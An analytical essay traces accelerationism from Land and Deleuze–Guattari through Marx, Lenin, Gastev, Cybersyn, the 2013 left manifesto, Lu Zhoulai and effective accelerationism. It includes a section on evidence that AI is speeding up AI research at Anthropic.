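He also supplied a rule for reading diagrams of cause and effect. A loop amplifies change if it has an even number of links where more of one thing leads to less of the next, and counteracts change if the number is odd. A modernising city attracts migrants and so grows further. It also produces more rubbish, which breeds bacteria, which cause disease, which reduces the population. Both loops operate at once, and whether the city grows depends on which is stronger at the time.

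### "Accelerate the process"

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, four years after the failed revolt of May 1968. They describe labour, money and desire as flows. Older societies code these flows with rules about who may marry whom and who may own what. Capitalism decodes and deterritorializes them, because anyone with money can buy what custom used to reserve for certain people.

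In the famous passage, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, which they compare to fascist economic policy. They then ask whether to go in the opposite direction, further into the movement of the market, because the flows may not yet be decoded enough. They suggest that revolutionaries should "accelerate the process" rather than withdraw from it, and they credit the phrase to Nietzsche.

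In his 1887 note, Nietzsche observed that Europeans were becoming more and more alike, and he wanted this levelling to go faster because he expected a stronger kind of human being to rise on top of it. His reason for wanting speed lay outside the process itself. Deleuze and Guattari also had an outside reason, since they were looking for a way out of capitalism.

Steven Shaviro, in *No Speed Limit* (2015), thinks readers have taken the passage out of context and stretched it much further than Deleuze and Guattari meant. It was partly a provocation aimed at Amin. In their theory, capitalism also restrains what it has freed, through what they call "violent and artificial reterritorialization". The market uproots peasants, for example, and then the nation, the police and the family give them a new place. A reader who considers both processes can take the passage as a call to break capitalism's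 own restraints rather than a call for more capitalism. In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Guattari warned that people who tear down every structure at once may end up under harsher ones.

### The Warwick unit and Land's argument

Land mostly ignored the other half of the passage. At Warwick he worked closely with Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and culture. In "Cyberpositive", an essay from the early 1990s, the two attack Wiener by name, treat his cybernetics as a defence of mankind against positive feedback, and side with positive feedback. Wiener therefore certainly influenced Land, though by provoking him. Maruyama's influence is harder to establish. Land's 2017 introduction mentions neither man, and by the 1990s he could have learned about amplifying loops from many other books.

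Plant's Cybernetic Culture Research Unit applied the same idea to culture in general. Its members held that cities, computer networks and dance music organise themselves from below, through loops that nobody designs, and that governments and universities later take credit for the results. Plant saw this as a liberation. She argued that men had treated both women and machines as instruments and were now losing control of both. Land named no group of people who would benefit. The unit also wrote theory as fiction and invented the concept of hyperstition, a fiction that helps to make itself true.

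Land set out his argument in pieces over more than twenty years. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from its enemy's resources. He quotes *Anti-Oedipus* and concludes from it that revolution has to move away from socialist regulation and towards an ever less restrained market.

In "Meltdown" (1994), Land writes that markets learn to manufacture intelligence, and he gives a series of dates: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, as with doubling times under kx², and the series converges on 2012. Land offers no measurements for his dates, whereas *Doomsday* drew on 24 estimates. He also calls the curve logistic, although a logistic curve flattens out.

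"Teleoplexy" (2014) is drier and more careful. Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as a detour in which people give up some consumption now to make better tools, which later produce more. Land argues that saving and toolmaking are parts of one activity, so economics and technology can be separated only formally. He admits that accelerationism has a real subject only if capital is a real thing with its own history, and not just a name for countless separate decisions.

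Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Markets and machines form one loop. Profits pay for better machines, and better machines bring in profits.
2. The loop builds intelligence, because competition rewards whatever calculates and plans better, whether that is a firm, a stock exchange or a computer.
3. Human control is only a brake. Laws, unions and customs can slow the loop, but they supply none of its power.
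4. The loop keeps getting faster and deliberation does not, so politics loses.

Land gives most of his 2017 introduction to the last step. He says the time available for any decision is shrinking, though people assume they will always have as much time to think as they used to. By the time a public debate about acceleration starts, it is too late to matter. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion crushes the fuel for a much larger one. In his account, the collapse of our capacity to decide and the explosion of modern industry are parts of a single mechanism, and mankind is the "temporary host, not its master".

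This is the most original part of the theory and in some ways the most plausible, since parliaments are slow and a law about a technology can easily arrive after the technology has changed. But a legislature can control a factory without changing as fast as the factory does. It can pass a general rule, such as a pollution limit or a licensing requirement, that continues to apply to new machines the legislators never imagined.

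### Brakes, labour and the missing strategist

The critic Mark Fisher, who had belonged to the Warwick unit as a student, made the most damaging objection. In "Terminator vs Avatar", first a talk in 2010, he argues that Land forgets the half of Deleuze and Guattari's account in which capitalism ties things down again. Fisher says capital can't eventually discard its human face, because it needs the family, the nation and old-fashioned sentiment to contain what it sets loose. If he is right, human institutions also support capital, since contracts need courts and investors need a state that will protect their property. Shaviro similarly recalls Marx's view that "counteracting factors" accompany every tendency and may even reverse it. In Maruyama's terms, Land describes the amplifying loop and treats the correcting ones as obstacles to it.

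Land writes in 2017 that the destruction of old forms is the whole of capitalism, apart from "its retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions". He would presumably reply that courts and nations are useful at one stage and can later be replaced by software and private enforcement. The equations don't rule this out, but it is a prediction, and for now the loop still depends on the institutions he calls brakes. His later alliance with neoreactionaries, who want a strong state freed from voters, also seems inconsistent with the claim that the state is just friction.

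Land says that anything able to feed acceleration consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". He uses this definition to reject left accelerationism, whose distinction between capitalism and technological progress he calls wholly artificial. But the Soviet Union industrialised rapidly in the 1930s without private capital, and by this definition its planning office was capital too. The definition therefore doesn't show whether acceleration requires private markets.

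Benjamin Noys objects that the theory leaves out workers. In his account, accelerationists dream of dissolving labour into the machine, and so treat a conflict that people still live through as already solved. Capitalism still depends on labour, and its crises lead more reliably to lower wages and longer hours than to technological breakthroughs. Land can answer that automation removes this dependence on labour. That answer was weak in 1994, when computers could do little of the work people were paid for, and it is much stronger now. But it leaves open who will own the machines and what will happen to the people.

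Ray Brassier, a philosopher who also studied at Warwick and later co-edited Land's essays, asks who is supposed to do the accelerating. Land replaces human agents with an impersonal process, so nobody is left to adopt a strategy. Brassier warned in 2010 that people who have tactics but no strategy will soon find their tactics used by somebody who has one. He thought this had happened to Land, whose attack on the human had ended up serving ordinary neoliberal capitalism. Land could reply that if capital is the only agent, there is nothing embarrassing about working for it. But that reply concedes Brassier's point, because it gives nobody a reason to join in.

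### Whether a process can recommend itself

Even if Land has described the loop correctly, it doesn't follow that anyone should favour it. An epidemic is also a positive feedback process, since infected people infect others, and an accurate model of one is mostly useful to people who want to stop it.

At times Land seems to agree. He calls the process inherently nihilistic and writes that it grows in order to grow. On those terms it serves no purpose, so no one can praise it. Yet on the same pages he says that the point of analysing capitalism "is to do more of it", a recommendation that needs a reason.

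He has perhaps three arguments available. One is that resistance is useless. But that gives nobody a reason to help, and resistance that delays a harmful change by twenty years greatly benefits the people who live through those years.

Another reason is that no one stands outside the process to judge it. "The process is the critique", Land writes, meaning that capitalism tests and overthrows its own arrangements more thoroughly than any philosopher could. But it tests them for profitability and growth. A bakery that goes bankrupt has failed that test, but it may still have made better bread than its surviving competitors. If Land replies that human standards of good bread are just products of the process, his preference for acceleration must be one too, and neither has authority over the other.

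The most serious reason for wanting this growth is that intelligence is valuable in itself. In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post, Land argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to improve itself will out-compete minds that pursue any other goal. He concludes that the growth of intelligence is the only coherent aim and that all others are temporary. Some people do value intelligence for its own sake. But Land's argument is about which minds will win, and winning doesn't show that something is valuable, since rats and weeds also win in many places. To give a reason for wanting that outcome, he has to add the premise that more intelligence is better even when it benefits nobody. He can hold that premise, but it doesn't follow from cybernetics.

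Land mostly presents his values as part of a diagnosis, and they get much of their force from his tone, which is that of someone reporting bad news. Marinetti also drew his values from a picture of life as combat, but he openly announced them as a new morality.

### The loop in AI research

For most of Land's writing career, the claim that machines build better machines was a loose metaphor, because people did the designing. AI research makes the claim testable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

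Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier pace, or 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power spent on training models, does not explain it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

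Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses another of METR's findings, that no obvious bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration over the next year. The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.)

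So the loop exists, but its exponent is still unknown. A growth rate that has doubled once fits kx², but it also fits ordinary exponential growth with a larger k. Only further doublings at shorter intervals could distinguish the two.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster research labour must become to double the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the required speedup in labour is the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises her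 rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. If such gains feed into the next round of research, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In Cotra's model, the exponent falls as easy ideas run out and rises as AI provides more help. Nobody outside the companies can yet measure which effect is larger. Von Foerster's population curve was based on far more data, but it failed because of a social change that the equation didn't include.

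*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes how much of the speed-up comes from AI. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computers to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, and finds that counting the extra computers brings AI's share below half. In one respect this makes the loop more like Land's, because it now runs through money and markets. But it also runs through chips and data centres, which, as Tadepalli himself concludes, governments can count and restrict.

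Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for faster progress, based on what it expects from future models.

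People are still part of the loop, however. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, 3,000 dollars of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on tiny datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the money unspent. The papers' original authors graded the results, and both rejected the work, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

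The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that a machine had done the work, and the models were older than the ones METR studied inside Anthropic. Still, the results suggest that in mid-2026 human judgement contributed to the loop as well as slowing it. Land would expect that contribution to shrink, and he may well be right.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly and think that self-improvement deserves serious study. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, which supply most of METR's published evidence, and its performance on open-ended ones. Above all, they expect the speed at which people and organisations change to determine how quickly AI transforms society. Narayanan had conceded in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that this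 way of thinking holds only until a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, upsets it.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. To Land, the trials would be one more brake, and a country that dropped them would pull ahead. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, since they don't want to protect every existing procedure and ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for instance with computer simulations. But trials are also how people find out whether a drug works. Some of the delay comes from official caution, and some from the time it takes to see whether patients with a slow disease are improving.

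## The left-wing argument for taking over the machines

Nick Land expects the loop between markets and machines to escape human control. Left accelerationists want people to take control of it, because they think capitalism creates the means to replace it. The argument goes back to Karl Marx, who gave different reasons at different times for welcoming capitalist progress.

### Marx on free trade and on machines

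In January 1848, Marx gave a speech in Brussels, *On the Question of Free Trade*, about Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain. British manufacturers had promised their workers cheap bread. Marx replied that cheap bread would let employers cut wages, and that machines would make the workers' position worse still. By his figures, Manchester had 1,088 cotton spinners in 36 factories in 1829. By 1841 it had 448, and they tended 53,353 more spindles than the 1,088 had.

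He then supported free trade anyway. He argued that tariffs protected old arrangements, while free trade broke them up and pushed the conflict between workers and owners "to the extreme point". Once no duty remained to blame for low wages, workers would also see that capital was responsible. This argument is close to what Benjamin Noys later called the politics of making things worse, and it depends on a prediction that failed. Britain kept free trade for some eighty years without a revolution, and real wages rose for much of that time.

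Ten years later Marx gave a more hopeful reason, in the notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*. Suppose a worker needs six hours to produce what she lives on but works twelve, and the employer keeps the product of the other six. New machines then double what she makes in an hour, so three hours cover her needs. Society could produce the same goods as before in a six-hour day, but the employer prefers to keep the day at twelve hours and take the product of nine.

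Marx calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it keeps reducing the labour that goods require while still treating labour time as the source of wealth. In the passage known as the "Fragment on Machines", he argues that this contradiction eventually breaks down an economy based on buying labour by the hour. The worker becomes a "watchman and regulator" who stands beside the production process, and wealth comes to depend on the "general intellect", the knowledge that a society has built into its machines. But Marx writes that machinery makes people work longer than they did with the crudest tools until the mass of workers take control of their own surplus labour.

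Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian open their accelerationist anthology with the Fragment, giving a prominent place to a few pages of notes. Martin Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, finds it at odds with the main line of Marx's thought and notes that the term "general intellect" occurs nowhere else in his work. Matteo Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, traces the phrase to the British campaign for popular education in the 1820s. Neither point shows that the Fragment is wrong, but history counts against part of it, since machines have multiplied output many times over and people still sell their labour by the hour. Marx was right that free time would not arrive automatically. Working hours fell in rich countries largely because unions and legislators forced them down.

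### Lenin and the German half of socialism

Lenin had to apply this idea in the spring of 1918, when his party governed a country of small farmers. His critics on the left accused him of drifting towards state capitalism, in which private firms work under state direction. Lenin replied that state capitalism would be a great step forward for Russia. He said he would gladly pay large, orderly firms 300 out of every 1,000 in goods, even if small profiteers were stealing only 200, because a workers' government could lower the price later.

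Lenin's model was Germany. He compared Germany and Russia to two chickens in one shell, each with half of what socialism needed. Germany had the engineering and the planned organisation, and Russia had the workers' state. Until a German revolution joined the halves, he argued, Russia had to copy Germany, using "dictatorial methods" if necessary.

In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek quote Lenin's statement that socialism is "inconceivable without large-scale capitalist engineering". They stop just before his next paragraph, where he says that socialism is equally inconceivable unless the proletariat rules the state. Without that condition, Lenin would only be recommending that a poor country imitate a rich one.

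Lenin applied the same test to Frederick Taylor's system of timing workers' movements, and he objected more to who owned the factories than to the timing itself. The Charnel-House (2011), a blog on the history of the avant-garde, notes that he embraced the system after the revolution, although he had called it the enslavement of man to the machine in a 1914 article. His position changed less than this suggests, because he had ended that article by predicting that Taylor's methods would one day help workers run production themselves.

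### The poets and the Institute of Labour

The Russian Futurists, a group of poets and painters, announced in 1912 that they would throw Pushkin and Tolstoy overboard from the ship of modernity. After the October Revolution, most of them supported the Bolsheviks, expecting the political revolution to clear the way for an artistic one. The government needed them because many established writers were keeping their distance from it. Anatoly Lunacharsky, the commissar for education, gave Futurists posts in his arts department and let them run a newspaper.

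The most famous of them was Vladimir Mayakovsky, who drew propaganda posters and wrote verse for the new state. *Artists in Revolution*, a study of the Russian avant-garde, describes the missionary fervour of his conversion and the religious ecstasy of his politics in poems such as "150,000,000". The poem is named for the population of Soviet Russia, embodied by a giant named Ivan who crosses the ocean to fight Woodrow Wilson in Chicago.

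On 6 May 1921 Lenin asked Lunacharsky whether he was not ashamed to have voted for printing 5,000 copies of the poem. Lenin called it "double-dyed stupidity", said that 1,500 copies would do "for libraries and cranks", and added that Lunacharsky should be flogged for his futurism. The same day he asked another official, Mikhail Pokrovsky, to limit the Futurists to two publications a year and to find some "reliable anti-futurists".

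Four weeks later Lenin was trying to find money for Aleksei Gastev, a metalworker, trade union leader and poet of factory life who had set up the Central Institute of Labour in 1920. Gastev wanted about half a million gold roubles for equipment. Lenin told the finance commissariat that the state couldn't pay that much and asked whether some of the Romanovs' money might buy at least something in Germany. *The Social Research on Operation at the Central Institute of Labor* (Gastev, Petrov and Selivanova, 2026) prints his note. Lenin had known Gastev since 1905, which no doubt helped, but the two decisions also show that he would pay people who loved machines to improve work and had no use for their verse.

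Gastev gave up poetry around this time. In a 1919 essay he had imagined workers so alike that a letter or number could identify them. At the institute he began with one movement, the blow of a hammer on a chisel. Soviet researchers of the time studied such movements by fixing small electric bulbs to a worker's arm and leaving a camera's shutter open, so the moving light drew a line on the plate. A slotted disc turning in front of the lens broke the line into dashes, and from their length and spacing the researchers could calculate the speed and force at each moment. They used these pictures to work out the most efficient movement, which instructors then taught in a replica of a workshop.

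Taylor's instruction cards each covered a particular operation, and Gastev adapted them into general cards that a worker could apply to any job. He rejected mere drill and said that his method cultivated the worker's inventiveness. According to Monoskop's *Central Institute of Labour*, the institute had trained more than 500,000 workers in 200 occupations by 1938, and its consulting company made it financially independent of the state from 1928.

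The Futurists did not last as long. In 1923 Mayakovsky founded the journal *LEF* (Left Front of the Arts) with money from the state publishing house. Its contributors wanted artists to stop making pictures for walls and to design clothes, posters and furniture for a workers' society. The journal needed official support, and Jangfeldt's *Mayakovsky* mentions a letter from that year in which the poet reports visiting Lunacharsky to discuss it. The Harvard Crimson's *Mayakovsky and the Russian Futurists* describes Trotsky's view that socialist art could not exist before a classless society did, and that the workers' present task was to build that society. *LEF* closed in 1925. Mayakovsky revived it as *New LEF* in 1927, left it the following year, and shot himself in 1930. In 1932 the party dissolved all independent writers' groups.

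Monoskop's *Aleksei Gastev* records that Gastev's official career was still rising in the 1930s. He joined the party in 1931, became head of the Soviet standards bureau in 1932, and in 1936 organised training for Stakhanovites, the workers whose record output the state held up as an example. The police arrested him in 1938 and shot him on 15 April 1939, and the government closed his institute. His execution doesn't show that the state had rejected his ideas, since the police were killing officials of every kind in those years and Soviet planners kept the production norms.

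Cunningham, in *A Marxist heresy?*, reports that Noys classes Gastev's work as "communist accelerationism". Gastev did want to raise the pace of work, but Williams and Srnicek mention neither him nor the Russian Futurists. Their ideas are probably alike because of their common reading of Marx and Lenin.

### The manifesto of 2013

Williams and Srnicek wrote out of frustration with the left. In *Speed Trials* (2015), a conversation with Salemy and Srnicek, Williams recalls a 2009 London conference on communism where celebrated philosophers had no strategy for using capitalism's worst crisis in seventy years. Srnicek had taken part in student occupations and Occupy London, and wanted to know why so much protest had changed nothing.

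Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams blame the left's weakness on "folk politics", a preference for the local, the spontaneous and the face-to-face. A protest camp can run itself by general assembly and still have no effect on global finance, because finance has no single place where a crowd can confront it. They also think tactics become less effective as opponents learn to counter them. They accept secrecy and hierarchy alongside open meetings.

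Williams and Srnicek accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration, which for them also involves direction. They argue that capitalism always heads towards profit and brings back old restraints, as when Thatcher and Reagan combined deregulation with Victorian family values. They say it also holds technology back, for instance through patent wars. They want a "navigational" acceleration, in which people explore where technology could go and choose among the possibilities.

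So they would keep the existing infrastructure of production, finance and logistics as a "springboard". A supermarket chain's stock-forecasting software, for example, might help a public body estimate what people need as easily as it helps the chain predict what they will buy. They deny that this is techno-utopianism. In their view, the left needs technology to win social conflicts, but technology will not end those conflicts.

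Taking over the machines would also require planning. Williams and Srnicek think it naive to expect a new economy to arise spontaneously after a revolution, and they want the left to learn economic modelling and data analysis. The financial crisis showed the danger of trusting mathematical models, but they blame the people who had authority over the models. They write that the "command of The Plan" must be combined with the improvised order of "The Network".

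The "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" develops its politics less than its economics. It defines democracy by its goal, collective self-mastery, and says that voting and discussion are not enough to define it. Any planner who claims to serve that goal could then call himself democratic, and Lenin's readiness to use dictatorial methods suggests where this may lead. The manifesto requires that people control authority collectively, but it describes no way of doing so.

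They end with three medium-term goals for the left. The first is to build an intellectual network like the Mont Pelerin Society, the club of free-market economists that Friedrich Hayek founded in 1947 and whose ideas reached governments in the 1970s. The second is to bring the media closer to popular control, and the third is to unite scattered groups of insecure workers into a force with class power. They hope that progress on each goal will speed up the others, in what they call a positive feedback loop.

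### Chile's Cybersyn

Left accelerationists' favourite precedent for planning is Project Cybersyn. Salvador Allende's socialist government, elected in Chile in 1970, had taken over much of the country's industry and had to coordinate it. In 1971 the government brought in Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician. Chile had very few computers, but officials found several hundred telex machines that the previous government had bought and never used. Factories sent their production figures by telex to Santiago, where software compared them with the expected range.

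If a figure went outside the range, the system was supposed to warn the factory first, and higher managers only if the factory failed to solve the problem within a set time. This is the negative feedback that Wiener admired and Land despised, so left accelerationists have taken something close to a thermostat as their model.

Cybersyn's clearest success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring the country to a halt. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct the trucks that were still running. This work required fast communication but very little forecasting. The futuristic control room in Santiago never came into regular use, and on 11 September 1973 the army overthrew Allende and ended the project.

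Williams and Srnicek praise Cybersyn for building democracy into the technology and attribute its failure to political and technical constraints. The army was certainly one of the political constraints. But they overstate how democratic the system was, because Beer wanted workers to help model their own factories and engineers did most of the modelling. Cybersyn operated only partially and for less than two years, which is too little to show whether such a system could run an economy, but it did show that a poor country could quickly put idle equipment to a use its buyers hadn't planned.

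### Basic income, shorter hours and the parties

Srnicek and Williams turned the manifesto into a programme in their book *Inventing the Future* (2015). In *The Future is the Past*, Janis lists the programme's four demands: full automation of production, a shorter working week, a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), and a weaker work ethic.

In the 2015 conversation, Srnicek defends basic income as more than redistribution. People who can live without a job can refuse a bad one, so the payment would strengthen workers and help them win further changes. He warns, however, that the most likely version is the one the free-market economist Milton Friedman wanted, in which the payment replaces public services and extends the market.

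Srnicek said then that basic income was making its way into the platforms of major parties, though he named none. Some did take it up. Benoît Hamon, the French Socialists' presidential candidate in 2017, made it his best-known proposal and won about 6 per cent of the vote. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2019 manifesto to pilot a basic income and to cut the average full-time week to 32 hours within ten years, and lost heavily. These parties adopted the same proposals as the book, but that doesn't show they did so because of it. Campaigners had promoted basic income for decades. Labour's finance spokesman, John McDonnell, commissioned his report on shorter hours from Robert Skidelsky, an economic historian and biographer of Keynes, who had argued for them independently.

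The word "accelerationism" faded faster than the proposals. In 2022 a reader commented under the manifesto on Critical Legal Thinking, "wondering where these ideas went".

### Whether the machines can change hands

Cunningham doubts that anyone can cleanly separate technology from capitalism. Owners shape machines as they develop them, so their purposes may be built into the design. Noys gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. It is among the fastest things capitalism has produced, but left accelerationists can find no use for it that they could endorse.

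The objection is strong against some machines but weak against others. A power station or a vaccine works much the same for any owner. Cunningham himself doesn't think that existing technology is capitalist "through and through", and he accepts that any socialist future would have to reuse some of it, but it is hard to tell which parts could be reused. Methods for controlling people at work seem the hardest to convert, and the Soviet case is the best evidence for that. After the owners changed, experts and bosses still told workers how to move and how much to produce. A defender can answer that Lenin's condition was not met, because the party ruled instead of the workers, but the methods themselves helped the party to rule the workers.

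The other question is who would take over the machines. Cunningham finds that the manifesto doesn't identify anyone beyond a passing reference to class power, and he suspects that a left-wing Mont Pelerin Society would be a club of experts. Srnicek replies that people confuse knowledge with the right to rule. He says that everyone defers to experts daily, and that the danger comes when experts become a ruling class, as happened in the Soviet Union and China. He proposes "a variety of mechanisms" to prevent this but doesn't describe them. The two come closest to saying who would take over when they propose basic income, but their answer is partly circular, since workers would need power to win the payment that is meant to give them power.

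Janis thinks three of the four demands would require the state to nationalise industry, and owners would not give it up peacefully. She cites the capital that fled France in the 1980s when a Socialist government tried fairly modest reforms. Her argument is too pessimistic about working hours. Marx's 1848 speech contains a counterexample, the Ten Hours Bill, which passed without anyone nationalising the mills when landowners sided with factory workers to take revenge on the manufacturers.

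Other critics on the left reject acceleration altogether. *Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts the manifesto with the position of the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, who holds that acceleration only adds to the power of capital. Wark (2013), in *Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, likes the manifesto's early attention to climate change but finds the text rather old-fashioned. Cunningham adds that steering technology is different from speeding it up, so "acceleration" is a poor name if Williams and Srnicek mainly want to redirect it. He quotes the artist Patricia Reed, who doubted that the manifesto would have been so popular under a more accurate title.

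### Lu Zhoulai and capitalism's breaking point

Lu Zhoulai, a professor at China's National Innovation Institute, published the speech *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* (roughly, "AI acceleration may become capitalism's perfect blasting point") in June 2026 and named the manifesto as one of his main sources. Lu (2026) claims that the American right has hijacked the left's programme since 2018 and, in Donald Trump's second term, merged it with state power.

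Lu sees a paradox in the right's attempt to rescue capitalism from slow growth by speeding up AI. Because profit still directs the process, it concentrates computing power, models and data in a few companies and sharpens social conflict, so the right is doing in the short term what the left once hoped for in the long term. In earlier technological revolutions, Lu argues, society had decades to adjust its institutions while railways or power grids spread, and most people eventually gained. With AI, a few firms took control within years, and labour's share of income is shrinking. He suggests that AI may be capitalism's last technological revolution.

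He is dismissive of basic income as the technology companies present it. He calls it pseudo-socialism because the public would receive a subsidy while the companies kept the productive assets. His objection is very close to Srnicek's worry about Friedman.

Lu's history is less convincing. Land was celebrating runaway capitalism in the 1990s, two decades before the manifesto, so the right already had its own accelerationism and did not need to steal the left's. Lu also says Williams and Srnicek wanted to heighten capitalism's contradictions until they reached a critical point, but that is closer to Marx's position in 1848. Williams and Srnicek wanted to seize the infrastructure and use it, which would be harder after a collapse.

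Lu's economic argument raises a serious worry. AI companies have grown large very quickly, and if people lose wages faster than prices fall, firms may struggle to sell what their machines make. But his claim that every new AI job in the United States destroys dozens of traditional ones is weak. At that rate, a few hundred thousand new jobs would have wiped out around ten million others, a loss that American employment figures don't show. Concentration also doesn't have to end in collapse, because a state under pressure can tax, regulate or break up a monopoly, as American governments did with Standard Oil.

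Lu offers an agent, which Williams and Srnicek could not. He says that the Chinese state directs AI according to national strategy and has tools beyond the market for handling the risks. This resembles the state capitalism that Lenin recommended in 1918, and it raises the same question of whether state direction gives workers control. Alibaba and DeepSeek are private companies, and state direction does not by itself put their workers in charge.

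## The case for accelerating AI from physics, growth and the cost of delay

Lu Zhoulai explains the American enthusiasm for AI as an attempt to rescue slow-growing capitalism, but the enthusiasts give their own reasons. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started effective accelerationism, appeals to thermodynamics. Marc Andreessen appeals to economic growth, the lives that faster AI would save, and the danger of losing to a rival country. These arguments don't depend on each other, so a reader can reject Verdon's physics and still be persuaded by Andreessen's economics.

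### Beff Jezos and his doctrine

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos invited people to join a new movement, effective accelerationism. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, he later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. He wrote the early texts with three other pseudonymous writers, including bayeslord. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then he was running Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for AI, so he had a commercial interest in the growth he recommended.

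Bayeslord denied critics' common assumption that the founders oppose all work on AI safety, writing that "reliability engineering is valuable work", but objected to letting fear direct the technology.

The fullest early statement of the doctrine is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published on 10 July. They interpret the work of the physicist Jeremy England to mean that matter receiving energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder. They say this process produces life, evolution and intelligence, as well as companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms". They argue that capitalism is a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the meta-organisms that use them best, an idea they credit to Nick Land.

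From this they conclude that people should help the process and follow the "will of the universe", which in practice means leaving new technologies to the market. They have no particular loyalty to biological life. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist, and both expect intelligence to move into other materials to spread to the stars.

### England's bound

A film of one bacterium dividing into two looks normal, and the same film run backwards looks absurd. Physicists can put a number on the difference. If a process is much more likely to run forwards than backwards, it must increase the total entropy of the world by at least the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this rule to things that copy themselves and derived a bound:

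ln(g/δ) ≤ βΔq + Δs_int

- g is the rate at which each replicator makes a copy of itself.
- δ is the rate at which a new copy falls back into exactly the ingredients it came from.
- Δq is the average heat that making one copy releases into the surroundings.
- β is one divided by the temperature, in units that make βΔq a pure number. βΔq is the entropy that the heat adds to the surroundings.
- Δs_int is the change in the internal entropy of the replicators and their ingredients when a new copy forms.

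The left-hand side comes from the ratio of two probabilities. In a very short time dt, a replicator produces a copy with probability g·dt, and a newly made copy reverts with probability δ·dt, so the ratio is g/δ.

If the right-hand side adds up to 10, the replicator can copy itself at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as fast as its copies fall apart. If it releases enough extra heat to raise the total to 11, the limit rises to about 60,000 times. This is the part of Verdon's claim that is true. England concluded that a replicator that releases more heat has the potential to grow faster, if nothing else about it changes.

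But the bound only sets a maximum growth rate, so a replicator can release enormous amounts of heat and hardly grow. And because the bound restricts only the ratio g/δ, a replicator can also grow faster by becoming more fragile. If one molecule falls apart once in four years and another once in four days, the second can copy itself up to 365 times as fast for the same heat. England used this to compare RNA with its sturdier relative DNA. He calculated that an RNA molecule that doubles every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA would need at least 16, so the same reaction couldn't power it. He saw this as a possible reason why RNA might have come first in the history of life.

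England was also impressed by how little heat bacteria waste. In the preprint, also called *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he estimated that *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat for a cell of its size, growth rate and durability. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* gave the published figure as no more than about six times the minimum. His praise for this efficiency fits poorly with the idea that nature rewards whatever produces the most entropy.

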